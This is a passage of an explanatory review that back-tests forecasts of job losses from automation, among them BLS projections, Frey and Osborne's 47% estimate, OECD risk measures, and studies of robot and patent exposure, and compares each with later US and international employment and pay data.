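This check is crude because the occupations are not a random sample, the 1999–2009 figures leave out the self-employed, and BLS did not have complete figures for that decade when it made its projections. But the result agrees with *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025), which found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but understates the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a review of earlier projections from inside BLS, concluded that their accuracy had not increased over time.

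### The occupations that automation writers named

Handel collected these occupations to test the claim, common in the 2010s, that AI and robots were about to displace workers much faster than earlier computers had. Books and reports making this claim tended to mention particular jobs in passing, and Handel took the examples from four widely cited ones: Frey and Osborne's study, *The Second Machine Age* by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, and McKinsey's 2017 report.

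This produced a list of 28 occupations, which Handel divided into two groups. The first group contains occupations that only the newer technologies were likely to affect, such as truck drivers, cleaners and translators. Cashiers, programmers, telemarketers and others whose work earlier computing had already affected make up the second. The totals below leave out radiologists, whom BLS does not count separately.

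| | 1999–2009 | 2008–18 | 2019–29, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer technologies only | +10.4% | +13.9% | +5.8% |
| Earlier computing as well | +7.1% | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| All the named occupations | +8.5% | +7.5% | +1.6% |
| All US jobs | +10.5% | +6.6% | +3.7% |

Employment in occupations where AI and robots were the main threat grew twice as fast as in the economy as a whole. Growth was weak in occupations that computers had been changing for decades. This suggests that AI and robots had not begun to displace many people by 2018, because displacement should have weakened employment most in the first group.

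Truck drivers were the most prominent example. Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years, and many writers expected driverless trucks to follow. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose 8.9%, from 1.80 million in 2008 to 1.96 million in 2018. BLS had projected a 12.9% increase, but the growth came after a decade of none. BLS projected that the number of drivers would grow a further 1.5% in 2019–29.

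Radiologists are a similar case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Handel counts 36,493 radiologists treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all physicians had fallen slightly since 2014, but growth in health care more than made up for it. Three years is too short to judge Hinton's prediction about the technology, but there was no early sign of a collapse in jobs.

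### Why such examples mislead

One problem is that an occupation's title can cover very different jobs. Some estimates put the number of truck drivers at risk from self-driving trucks at three million, including people who deliver and sell goods on local rounds. Even some heavy-truck drivers, such as those who drive cement trucks, never make the long motorway journeys that best suit driverless vehicles.

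The median US occupation has only about 54,000 jobs, so the collapse of a typical one would barely change total US employment. Handel cites a claim that software had put hundreds of thousands of tax preparers at risk, although the occupation never had as many as 100,000 jobs. Occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018 lost 4.4 million in total, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999.

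Writers also tend to blame the newest technology for declines that have older or simpler causes. BLS attributes the fall in telemarketing mostly to caller ID and do-not-call registries. Writers often overlook demand as well. Warehouse robots spread in the 2010s, but online shopping grew so fast that the number of labourers moving freight and stock rose by 27.5%, when BLS had projected a slight fall.

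### Whether official projections lag technology

Frey and Osborne objected that BLS projections are slow to reflect new technology. Handel answered that BLS projected the named occupations as a group would grow by 7.8% in 2008–18 and they grew by 7.5%, so there is no sign of systematic bias.

That close match is partly luck, because BLS was far too pessimistic about warehouse labourers and far too optimistic about programmers, and these errors offset each other. A fairer comparison allows for the weak economy. BLS expected the occupations already affected by computing to grow 3.0 points more slowly than all jobs, and they grew 3.9 points more slowly. The objection is therefore weak for the group as a whole but stronger for the occupations in steepest decline. In 2010, after telemarketing had lost more than a third of its jobs in a decade, BLS projected that it would grow by 7% over the next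 ten years, but it shrank by almost half.

BLS had projected stable employment in retail sales, one of the occupations Handel studied, but Heppner reports that employment began to fall after 2014.

Handel also relies on the projections to 2029 as evidence that no break with the past is coming. This part of the argument is close to circular, because BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and would project smooth change whether or not a break was coming. BLS now acknowledges that AI could make future progress faster than in the past, but it still projects a gradual decline in office and administrative support, of about 762,000 jobs (3.9%) over 2024–34.

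## The 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, an engineer, both at Oxford, asked which jobs machines could take over if machine learning and robotics developed as specialists expected, rather than assuming steady progress as BLS did. Other researchers applied their probabilities for US jobs to Japan, South Africa and many other countries, and by August 2019 the paper had more than 4,100 citations, according to Coelli and Borland.

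Frey and Osborne started from the routine-task model of Autor, Levy and Murnane but thought machine learning, which needs no written rules, had made it out of date. They therefore treated any task, routine or not, as open to automation unless it involved one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence (such as negotiating or caring for people).

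### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They had help from a group of machine-learning researchers and a workshop at Oxford. They read each occupation's O\*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do its tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task, and a 0 otherwise. By Coelli and Borland's count, 37 occupations got a 1, including cashiers, dishwashers and loan officers, and 33 got a 0, including surgeons, clergy and fashion designers.

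Next, they picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent the three bottlenecks. Most of these ratings show what level of an ability a job requires. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

They then trained a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. This is a statistical method that learns how the labels depend on the ratings without assuming a straight-line relationship. One rating can matter only when another is high, for example. The classifier gives each occupation a number f, which is high if its nine ratings resemble those of occupations labelled 1 and low if they resemble those of occupations labelled 0. It converts f into a probability:

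P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and an f of 0 gives 0.5. An occupation unlike any of the 70 also gets a probability near 0.5. Frey and Osborne used this method to extend their 70 labels to 702 occupations, which covered 97% of US employment.

Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, using 100 random splits. It scored 0.89 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The labels were therefore consistently related to the nine ratings, but the check could not show that the labels were right, because the same people had labelled both halves.

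Frey and Osborne expected some of their labels to be mistaken and used the classifier's probabilities even where they contradicted the labels. They had labelled waiters as not automatable and surveyors as automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable and surveyors 0.38.

"The Future of Employment" classed an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of automation was at least 0.7. These occupations made up 47% of US employment in 2010. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk, and 33% were at low risk, meaning a probability below 0.3.

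The total counts every job in occupations to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.7 of being fully automatable, and none in the others. It includes all carpenters (0.72) but no hotel maids (0.69). The 47% is therefore the share of workers in these high-risk occupations, not the share of work that machines could do or the probability that an average worker will lose their job.

### What Frey and Osborne said about job losses

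Frey and Osborne wrote in the paper, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They said they had left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, as well as the possibility that workers would move on to other tasks when machines took over some of their old ones. They repeated the disclaimer when a journal published the paper in 2017.

Other passages read much more like a forecast. Frey and Osborne expected that high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which automation would first spread through transport, logistics, office support and factory production, then slow until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks. They also wrote that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated".

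Because of the disclaimer, a back-test cannot refute the 47% figure, which is a claim about what is technically possible. But the looser statements gave readers some grounds to expect heavy job losses by the early 2030s, and those statements can be tested.

### Problems with the construction

Coelli and Borland object mainly to the hand labels, since the rest of the estimate depends on them. The group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, and the classifier gave them a score of 0.94. Yet the tasks O\*NET lists for the occupation include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and developing new accounting systems. It is hard to see how anyone who read that list in 2013 could have concluded that machines could do all of it.

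The wording of the question may have contributed. Raters were told to assume that the necessary data would be available, but collecting data is a large part of many jobs. Coelli and Borland looked at the 13 professional, technical and similar occupations that the group had labelled automatable. In 12 of them, getting information was at least as important as in the average occupation.

The classifier also produced some odd results for occupations that nobody had labelled. For example, it gave barbers a 0.80 probability of being automatable, compared with 0.11 for hairdressers, whom the group had labelled as not automatable.

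Another problem concerns dexterity. If perception and manipulation are bottlenecks, jobs that require more of them should be safer. Frey and Osborne's own averages show the opposite:

| Bottleneck | O\*NET rating | Low-risk occupations | High-risk occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |
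| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 1 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 34 |

High-risk occupations score lower on all six creative and social ratings, as expected, but higher on all three ratings for perception and manipulation. This is partly because jobs requiring dexterity tend to require less originality and persuasion. When Coelli and Borland put all nine ratings into a simpler model of the labels, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces made an automatable label less likely. Finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely, the opposite of what a bottleneck to automation should do. These separate effects are not reliable, because there are only 70 occupations and the ratings overlap so much. Still, dexterity did little to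 lower an occupation's final score. Roofers got 0.90 and restaurant cooks 0.96.

A true bottleneck should also block automation by itself. A job that needs a surgeon's dexterity is hard to automate even if it requires no creativity. Coelli and Borland doubt that the classifier was flexible enough to learn that one bottleneck is sufficient.

The 47% figure also depends on the cut-off for high risk. Using slightly different employment data, Coelli and Borland calculated that 48% of jobs were at high risk with a cut-off of 0.7, 64% with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9. Nothing in the method favours 0.7 over the alternatives, so the 47% should have come with a range at least that wide.

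### The 9% estimate

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) offered the best-known alternative in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They objected to treating whole occupations as automatable, since even high-risk occupations contain many tasks that are hard to automate. People with the same job title may also do quite different work.

In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the Survey of Adult Skills, an international survey in which workers report the tasks they do. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities were related to the tasks that American workers reported, then used this relationship to calculate a separate probability of automation for each worker. By this method, only 9% of US jobs were at high risk.

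Coelli and Borland argue that the difference between this result and the 47% mainly reflects coarse data, though many people took the result as a correction and attributed most of the difference to variety within occupations. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, while Frey and Osborne had 702 occupations, and averaging across a broad group hides the extremes. Suppose half of a group are accountants, at 0.94, and half are management analysts, at 0.13. When the two occupations are scored separately, half of the group exceeds the 0.7 cut-off. But the group's average is about 0.54, and if the survey's questions about tasks do not distinguish the two occupations well, the model will put everyone near that average and nobody above the cut-off.

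If Coelli and Borland are right, the 9% is not a better estimate of the same quantity. Arntz and colleagues also started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistakes in the hand labels carried over into their estimate. The point about variety within occupations is still sound, but the size of the drop from 47% to 9% is poor evidence of how much that variety matters.

### Whether the high-risk jobs did worse

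Coelli and Borland tested whether the score could explain any of the differences in employment growth among US occupations from 2013 to 2018. They did not require it to match the actual changes, because Frey and Osborne had considered only technology.

High-risk occupations grew by 7.4% and the rest by 10.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicts growth better than the high-risk category does. An increase in probability from 0 to 1 is associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth over the five years, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the probabilities account for only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations. Atalay's figure of 18.5% is not directly comparable, because it is for changes in occupations' shares of employment over a longer period.

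Much of the score's success comes from the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Frey and Osborne rated 81% of routine cognitive employment as high risk but only 12% of non-routine cognitive employment. When Coelli and Borland controlled for the routine categories, the 6.6-point difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The same happened when they controlled for routine task intensity. But routine task intensity was not clearly significant in that comparison either, so the two scores may overlap too much to separate with five years of data.

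As Atalay's test also suggests, the score helped predict which jobs would do badly, but a forecaster could have got most of the same information from the routine categories.

The score was very wrong for at least one occupation where it departed from those categories. Personal care aides do non-routine manual work, but Frey and Osborne gave them a 0.74 probability of automation. The number of aides nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

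Dexterity may have been another useful predictor that the score failed to capture. Coelli and Borland found that the third of jobs requiring the least perception and manipulation grew about 6 points more slowly than the middle third. Frey and Osborne's theory predicts this, but the relationship was reversed in their score. The evidence is not strong, because the jobs requiring the most perception and manipulation also grew somewhat more slowly than the middle third.

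*Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a similar result over a longer period, with a correlation of −0.26 between Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and job growth from 2013 to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had a probability of 0.99, grew by 16.4%. Employment of recreational therapists, whom Frey and Osborne had ranked as the safest of all 702 occupations, fell by 8.9%.

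### The OECD's test in 21 countries

In 2018, Nedelkoska and Quintini built the OECD's own measure of automation risk from the same survey of workers' tasks. By this measure, 14% of jobs are at high risk on average across countries, and 10% in the United States. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) describes Georgieff and Milanez's back-test of the measure, which covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019.

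The OECD divided 38 broad occupations into a riskier half and a safer half. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half and by 18% in the safer half. The OECD concluded that its estimates had predicted employment growth well.

The OECD measure ranked occupations better than Frey and Osborne's score did in the United States. The result is less impressive than it looks because the OECD did not compare its measure with simpler predictors, such as routine work or past trends. Technology, health and management jobs were in the safer half, and most people in 2012 could have expected those jobs to grow without a new measure. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk of any occupation but were the second fastest growing.

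The share of jobs that the measure classed as high risk ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia, but employment did not grow more slowly in countries with higher shares. This held after Georgieff and Milanez controlled for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market policies. One possible reason is that automation lowered prices and raised demand, as in the demand example in the first section. Productivity did grow faster in countries with higher shares, which fits that explanation, but the OECD calls this evidence only suggestive.

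The results for less educated workers show why slow job growth in an occupation need not cause unemployment. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Yet the employment rate of less educated people did not fall relative to that of other groups. There were fewer openings for them, but their share of the working-age population also fell, by about 4 percentage points, so there were fewer of them to employ.

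### A comparison that reaches 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, followed 70 of Frey and Osborne's occupations from 2019 to 2024. On average, employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations and by 6% in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

The averages conceal very different outcomes:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employment, 2019–24 |
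|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Models | 0.98 | +131% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | −47% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck operators | 0.93 | +28% |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −7% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | +26% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | −16% |

These averages are unweighted, so small occupations count as much as large ones. Leaving out just one occupation, models, lowers the high-risk average from −3% to about −6%, the same as the medium-risk average. The score then distinguishes low-risk occupations from the rest, but not high-risk occupations from medium-risk ones.

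The sample is not representative either. Broady and colleagues took their occupations from lists of the 40 most suited and the 40 least suited to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period. Their results are consistent with the earlier tests, which found the ranking somewhat informative, but they cannot show how well it worked for the labour market as a whole.

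### The size of the losses

The US had 7.4% more high-risk jobs in 2018 than in 2013. If those jobs had disappeared at a steady pace over 20 years, as the estimate could be taken to mean, a quarter of them would have been gone by 2018.

Machines may still have taken over some high-risk jobs, because a growing economy can hide displacement. Without automation, employment in these occupations might have grown by 11%, like the rest. But even if automation caused the whole difference in growth, that would be 3.5% of high-risk jobs in five years, far less than the disappearance of entire occupations.

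Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, used employment data for 2010 to 2023 to compare predictions of mass job loss with BLS projections of gradual change. The data strongly supported the BLS projections, and Handel found little evidence of any break with earlier trends.

### Pay and low-paid work

Because low-paid occupations had the highest estimated probabilities of automation, Frey and Osborne also predicted that automation would now mainly replace low-paid workers, ending job polarisation.

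This had not happened by 2018. In Coelli and Borland's data, cleaning, food service, personal care and other non-routine manual jobs, which tend to be badly paid, grew by about 12%, roughly the same as professional, technical and managerial jobs. Routine office and sales work still grew slowly.

The score has not predicted pay either. In Broady and colleagues' sample, average wages between 2019 and 2024 rose by 26% in high-risk occupations, 21% in medium-risk ones and 22% in low-risk ones. Excluding modeling, where pay more than doubled, the high-risk figure is about 23%, so the groups barely differ. These averages are not adjusted for inflation or for changes in who holds the jobs.

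### The timing

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" will end in about 2030 if counted from their employment data, or in 2033 if counted from publication. High-risk employment did not fall during the first decade, although they expected a wave of automation "relatively soon."

The method gave little basis for the suggestion that the probabilities form a timeline. The labels had no dates, so a probability of 0.95 indicates fairly high confidence in the label, not that automation would come sooner than at 0.75. Few occupations had middling probabilities, which Frey and Osborne interpreted as a "technological plateau". Coelli and Borland think this gap is much more likely a by-product of the statistics, because a model of this kind, trained on a nearly even split of ones and zeros, pushes most of its predictions towards zero or one.

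Some of the expected declines may have come late. The economist Gad Levanon finds that US clerical work has recently begun to fall. The number of customer service representatives, an occupation of 2.9 million people, grew by 3.2% a year in 2015–19 but shrank by 4.2% a year in 2023–25. A back-test ending in 2018 would have missed this decline. Frey and Osborne had placed office support in the first wave of automation, although they gave customer service representatives only a 0.55 probability of being automated.

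The technology also developed in a different order than Frey and Osborne expected. They had given writers and application developers a probability of automation of about 0.04, and heavy-truck drivers 0.79. Their example of a hard creative task was making a subtle joke, which they thought would require a store of knowledge comparable to a person's. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans, and a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people.

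In 2023, after chatbots had spread, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects on employment (Fortune, 2023). Employment figures up to then suggested that they had overestimated these effects. Both could be true, since Frey and Osborne could have underestimated what machines would soon be able to do with language while overestimating how quickly employers would replace people in jobs such as truck driving. If office employment keeps falling until 2033, their score will look more accurate in later back-tests, partly because of language models that nobody had in mind when labelling the 70 occupations.

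## Industrial robots: scores based on adoption and on patents

Researchers can count the industrial robots that employers have already bought, whereas Frey and Osborne had to judge which machines employers would be able to use in the future. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, surveys robot suppliers every year. It counts only machines that run automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. It excludes looms and cranes because each has a single purpose.

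The number of industrial robots in the United States and western Europe grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, long enough ago for economists to see what happened to jobs afterwards. Some have measured exposure with robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which record actual adoption. Others have used the text of robot patents, which describes only what inventors think robots can do.

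### Robots per thousand workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured the exposure of places instead of occupations. For each of the 722 local labour markets that Autor and Dorn had compared, they calculated:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

An industry that grows will buy more robots even if the technology does not change, so Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract the robots that growth alone would explain. If an industry goes from one robot per thousand workers to five while its output grows by 50%, the increase counts as 3.5 instead of 4. They divide the number of robots by the number of workers in 1990, so an industry does not look more robotised just because it laid people off.

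Here is the calculation for two regions, with invented numbers:

| Industry | Robots added per thousand workers | Share of jobs, region A | Share of jobs, region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 20 | 10% | 0% |
| Metal products | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Textiles | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Everything else | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Exposure | | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Factories provide 15% of the jobs in each of two hypothetical regions, but one region is five times as exposed to robots because it makes cars. In real cities, exposure was about one robot per thousand workers higher in Pittsburgh than in Omaha, and about nine per thousand higher in Detroit than in West Palm Beach.

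Simply comparing such regions could mislead, because firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly. If unions push up wages at US carmakers, for example, the carmakers might both automate and cut staff. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics, to predict adoption in each US industry. They then estimated the effect of only this predicted adoption, which should reflect advances in technology and not problems at American firms. For the same reason, they calculated each region's predicted adoption from its mix of industries in 1970, before robots were common.

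The method would still fail if something other than robots, such as competition from China, had harmed the same industries in both the United States and Europe. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for Chinese imports and for the share of routine jobs, and the results barely changed. The more exposed regions had also not been doing worse than other regions between 1970 and 1990.

Industries with many routine jobs were no more likely than others to adopt robots (the correlation was −0.01), so a routine-task score would not have predicted which industries would adopt them. In the exposed regions, though, most of the job losses were in routine manual occupations such as assembly and welding.

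### What happened to US jobs and pay

The estimates below are for one additional robot per thousand workers, which is roughly how many the United States added between 1993 and 2007.

| | In the exposed region, relative to others | In the country as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population in work | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Hourly pay | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |

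Region A in the example has two more robots per thousand workers than region B. By these estimates, the share of region A's population in work would fall by about 0.8 percentage points and pay by about 1.5%, both relative to region B.

The national effect is smaller because robots make goods cheaper for buyers in other regions, and the profits go to owners all over the country. The regional data do not show how large these benefits are, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated them with a model. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%. Applying the regional estimate to the whole country would give a loss of about 756,000 jobs, while the model gives about 400,000. They advise more caution about the national figure.

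Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the jobs lost in exposed regions. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, probably because people who had lost work or taken pay cuts spent less locally. An occupational exposure score would miss these losses because robots did not take over the tasks in those jobs.

Unemployment figures would also have left out most of the effect, because about three quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force instead of looking for a job. More people claimed retirement and disability benefits.

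The estimates have been fairly stable across drafts. An earlier version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduces employment by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and pay by 0.25 to 0.5%. The later national figures fall within these ranges.

The end date matters more. When Acemoglu and Restrepo moved the end of their regional comparison from 2007 to 2014, the estimated fall in employment shrank from 0.39 to 0.25 points, while the estimated fall in pay grew from 0.77% to 1.13%. They suggest that some jobs may have come back as local pay fell. If so, anyone back-testing on employment alone would wrongly conclude that the harm was fading, when part of it had shifted from jobs to pay.

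### Results from other countries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reached a more favourable conclusion in *Robots at Work* (2018), which used the same IFR data but compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and raised wages. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

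Germany is an especially useful comparison because it had far more robots per worker than the United States and researchers studied it with nearly the same regional method. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs. The total was roughly 275,000 jobs between 1994 and 2014, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment. New service jobs fully offset the jobs lost to robots.

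Most factory workers who already had a job kept it. *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier version of the paper that followed individual workers, found that robots had not raised their risk of displacement. Many changed occupation but stayed at the same workplace. Manufacturing employment shrank because firms created fewer jobs for young people entering the labour market. Routine employment in the United States declined in a similar way, because fewer people moved into it.

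On this evidence, an exposure score would have correctly predicted that factory occupations would shrink. But a welder who read it as a personal forecast would have worried too much, and a school leaver hoping to become a welder might have worried too little.

### Why studies of the same machines disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Graetz and Michaels compare industries, so they count jobs lost at a car plant but not those lost at nearby restaurants. Since about two thirds of the US job losses were outside manufacturing, this could account for much of the gap between their results and those of Acemoglu and Restrepo.

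Comparisons of firms tend to show even more favorable effects on employment. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots added workers while their competitors lost them, and that overall employment fell. Looking only at the adopters would have suggested that robots create jobs.

However, both studies compared local labour markets, so the unit of analysis cannot explain why Germany differed from the United States. Exposed German regions gained jobs in business services, while Acemoglu and Restrepo found no reliable gains in any sector in exposed US regions. The difference between the countries therefore seems real, at least for the years studied.

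One possible reason is that Germany exported more than six times as much robotics equipment per worker as the United States, so some of the jobs that robots created may have been in making and servicing them. German employers may also have been more willing to retrain people instead of dismissing them, or under more pressure from unions and works councils to do so. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

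Trade also complicates comparisons between regions of a country. If robots help region A's factories win customers from region B's, employment falls in region B, and region A looks better by comparison. But cheaper goods make region A look worse by comparison, because they help people in region B too. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) also used a model to estimate some of the national effects.

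The headline measure, the share of people in work, can understate local job losses when workers move away, because they are no longer counted in either employment or the population. In one of Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, an additional robot per thousand workers reduced a region's total employment by 2%, of which 0.5 points came from a fall in population and 1.5 points from a lower share of people in work. The estimates of migration are imprecise, but they suggest that the headline measure leaves out about a quarter of the local job losses. Some of the people who moved will have found work elsewhere, so not all of the local losses are losses to the country.

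### Scores from the text of patents

Regional exposure does not rank occupations. *Labour saving automation and occupational exposure* (2023) also objects that robot counts by industry are an indirect measure and may mix up the effect of the machines with other features of the firms and industries that buy them. The economist Michael Webb had matched machines to tasks more directly in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020).

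Webb's method compares the actions described in patents with those described in job tasks. Software extracts verb-noun pairs from patents, so a patent for "a robot for welding car frames" gives the pair "weld frame". It does the same for the tasks in O\*NET, where "weld metal parts" gives "weld part". Webb grouped nouns into broader categories so that a frame and a part can count as the same kind of thing. An occupation's score depends on how often the pairs in its tasks appear in the patents, with more weight on important tasks.

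Suppose "weld part" makes up 0.6% of the pairs in robot patents, "inspect surface" 0.2%, and "train apprentice" never appears. A welder with these three tasks, all equally important, would score (0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.27%. The score means little by itself, so Webb used it to rank occupations.

The same procedure works for any technology that has patents. Webb used keywords to select patents for robots, software and AI, and calculated separate scores for each technology. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports that Webb compiled 8,000 pairs from 16,400 AI patents.

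The method avoids the main weakness of Frey and Osborne's score, its reliance on a panel of experts, but it relies instead on the judgement of inventors and patent lawyers. A pair can be common in patents because many companies are competing to solve a problem that none has solved, and a task that machines already do well may attract few new patents.

### Testing the robot and software scores

Robots and software had been spreading for decades, so Webb could compare their exposure scores with changes in US employment and pay from 1980 to 2010. Webb compared occupations within the same industry so that the decline of a whole industry, such as textiles, would not count as an effect of technology. The table shows the difference between an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three quarters of the way up.

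| Score | Share of the industry's employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9 to 18% lower | 8 to 14% lower |
| Software | 7 to 11% lower | 2 to 6% lower |

Both scores ranked occupations in the right order for employment and pay. They did better on pay than Frey and Osborne's score did.

The test was still done in hindsight. O\*NET did not exist in 1980, so nobody could have calculated these scores at the start of the period. The technologies were also chosen in hindsight, since by 2020 people already knew that robots and software had mattered. The test also has no data on which employers bought robots, so it cannot rule out that exposed occupations declined for other reasons, such as imports.

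Webb then used these results to project the effects of AI, assuming that it would affect exposed occupations as robots and software had. The AI score was highest for well-paid occupations, whereas the robot score was highest for low-paid ones and the software score for those in the middle. Webb therefore projected that AI would narrow the pay gap between high and low earners but would not reduce the pay of the top 1%.

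The forecast for AI depends mostly on that assumption. Robots and software, the two historical cases, had fairly similar effects on employment, but the effect on pay was at least twice as large for robots as for software. A forecaster would therefore have to decide whether AI is more like robots or software, and the patents do not show which.

Early wage data went against the projection. In the United States between 2011 and 2021, wages fell with exposure to robot and software patents but rose with exposure to AI patents, and the positive relationship was stronger in the second half of the period. These data end before chatbots became common, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI. Still, they show that a method can predict the direction of wage effects correctly for two technologies and wrongly for a third, at least for a time.

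### What adoption data add

A patent score reflects only what machines are capable of doing, while a count of robots also shows whether employers have adopted them. This makes the count much better for measuring effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo could say that each robot eliminated about six local jobs because they could divide the jobs lost by the number of robots. Webb could report only that more exposed occupations did worse than less exposed ones.

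Patent-based scores have some advantage for forecasting, because researchers can calculate them before most firms have heard of the technology. Robot counts are available only after firms have bought the robots.

Industrial robots provide some evidence that a technology's capabilities can predict where it will be adopted. Graetz and Michaels measured the share of each industry's occupations that involve tasks robots can do. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, this measure closely matches the industries where robots later spread. Adoption in Europe also predicted adoption in the United States well. An American forecaster in 2000 could therefore have identified the most exposed industries from European adoption, but neither method would have predicted the number of robots.

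*Artificial intelligence and jobs* applies the regional method to AI in the United States from 2000 to 2020. Nobody counts AI systems the way the IFR counts robots, so the paper measures local exposure by the growth of jobs in AI-related professions. It finds that employment in more exposed areas fell relative to other areas. Hiring AI specialists is a rougher sign of adoption than buying a robot, since a firm can use an AI product without employing anyone who builds one. Hiring would be an even rougher sign of adoption for chatbots, which arrived after the study period.

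### Forecasts of robot job losses

Acemoglu and Restrepo also made a conditional forecast for 2015 to 2025 that can now be checked. They took two scenarios for the spread of robots from a 2015 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report and multiplied them by their own estimates of each robot's effect on jobs and pay.

| BCG scenario | World stock of robots by 2025 | Effect on share of Americans in work | Effect on US pay |
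|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Four times as many | −1 point | −2% |
| Conservative | Less than three times as many | −0.6 points | −1% |

The conservative scenario was about right for the world as a whole. The IFR counted roughly 1.6 million industrial robots in 2015 and 4.7 million in 2024, nearly three times as many.

For the United States, both scenarios were much too high. The aggressive one implied adding 5.25 robots per thousand workers, or about 630,000 robots at Acemoglu and Restrepo's conversion rate. The country had fewer than 400,000 robots in 2023, and at least 180,000 of those were installed by 2014, so it added at most about 220,000, or 1.8 per thousand workers. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, that would lower the share of Americans in work by less than 0.4 percentage points. The scenarios were too high because most of the new robots went to other countries, above all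 China, which had more than two million by 2024.

The share of American adults in work rose slightly, from 59.3% in 2015 to about 60% in 2024. The forecast was for employment relative to what it would have been without the additional robots, so this rise does not refute the estimated effect of each robot. An effect of a few tenths of a point is also far too small to detect in national figures that also reflect a recovery, a pandemic and an ageing population.

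Other forecasts cannot be checked until 2030. Wolters cites a 2019 headline that robots would replace up to 20 million factory jobs by that year. Wolters also notes that the media most often quoted the midpoint of McKinsey's range, which was 400 million jobs lost worldwide by the same year.

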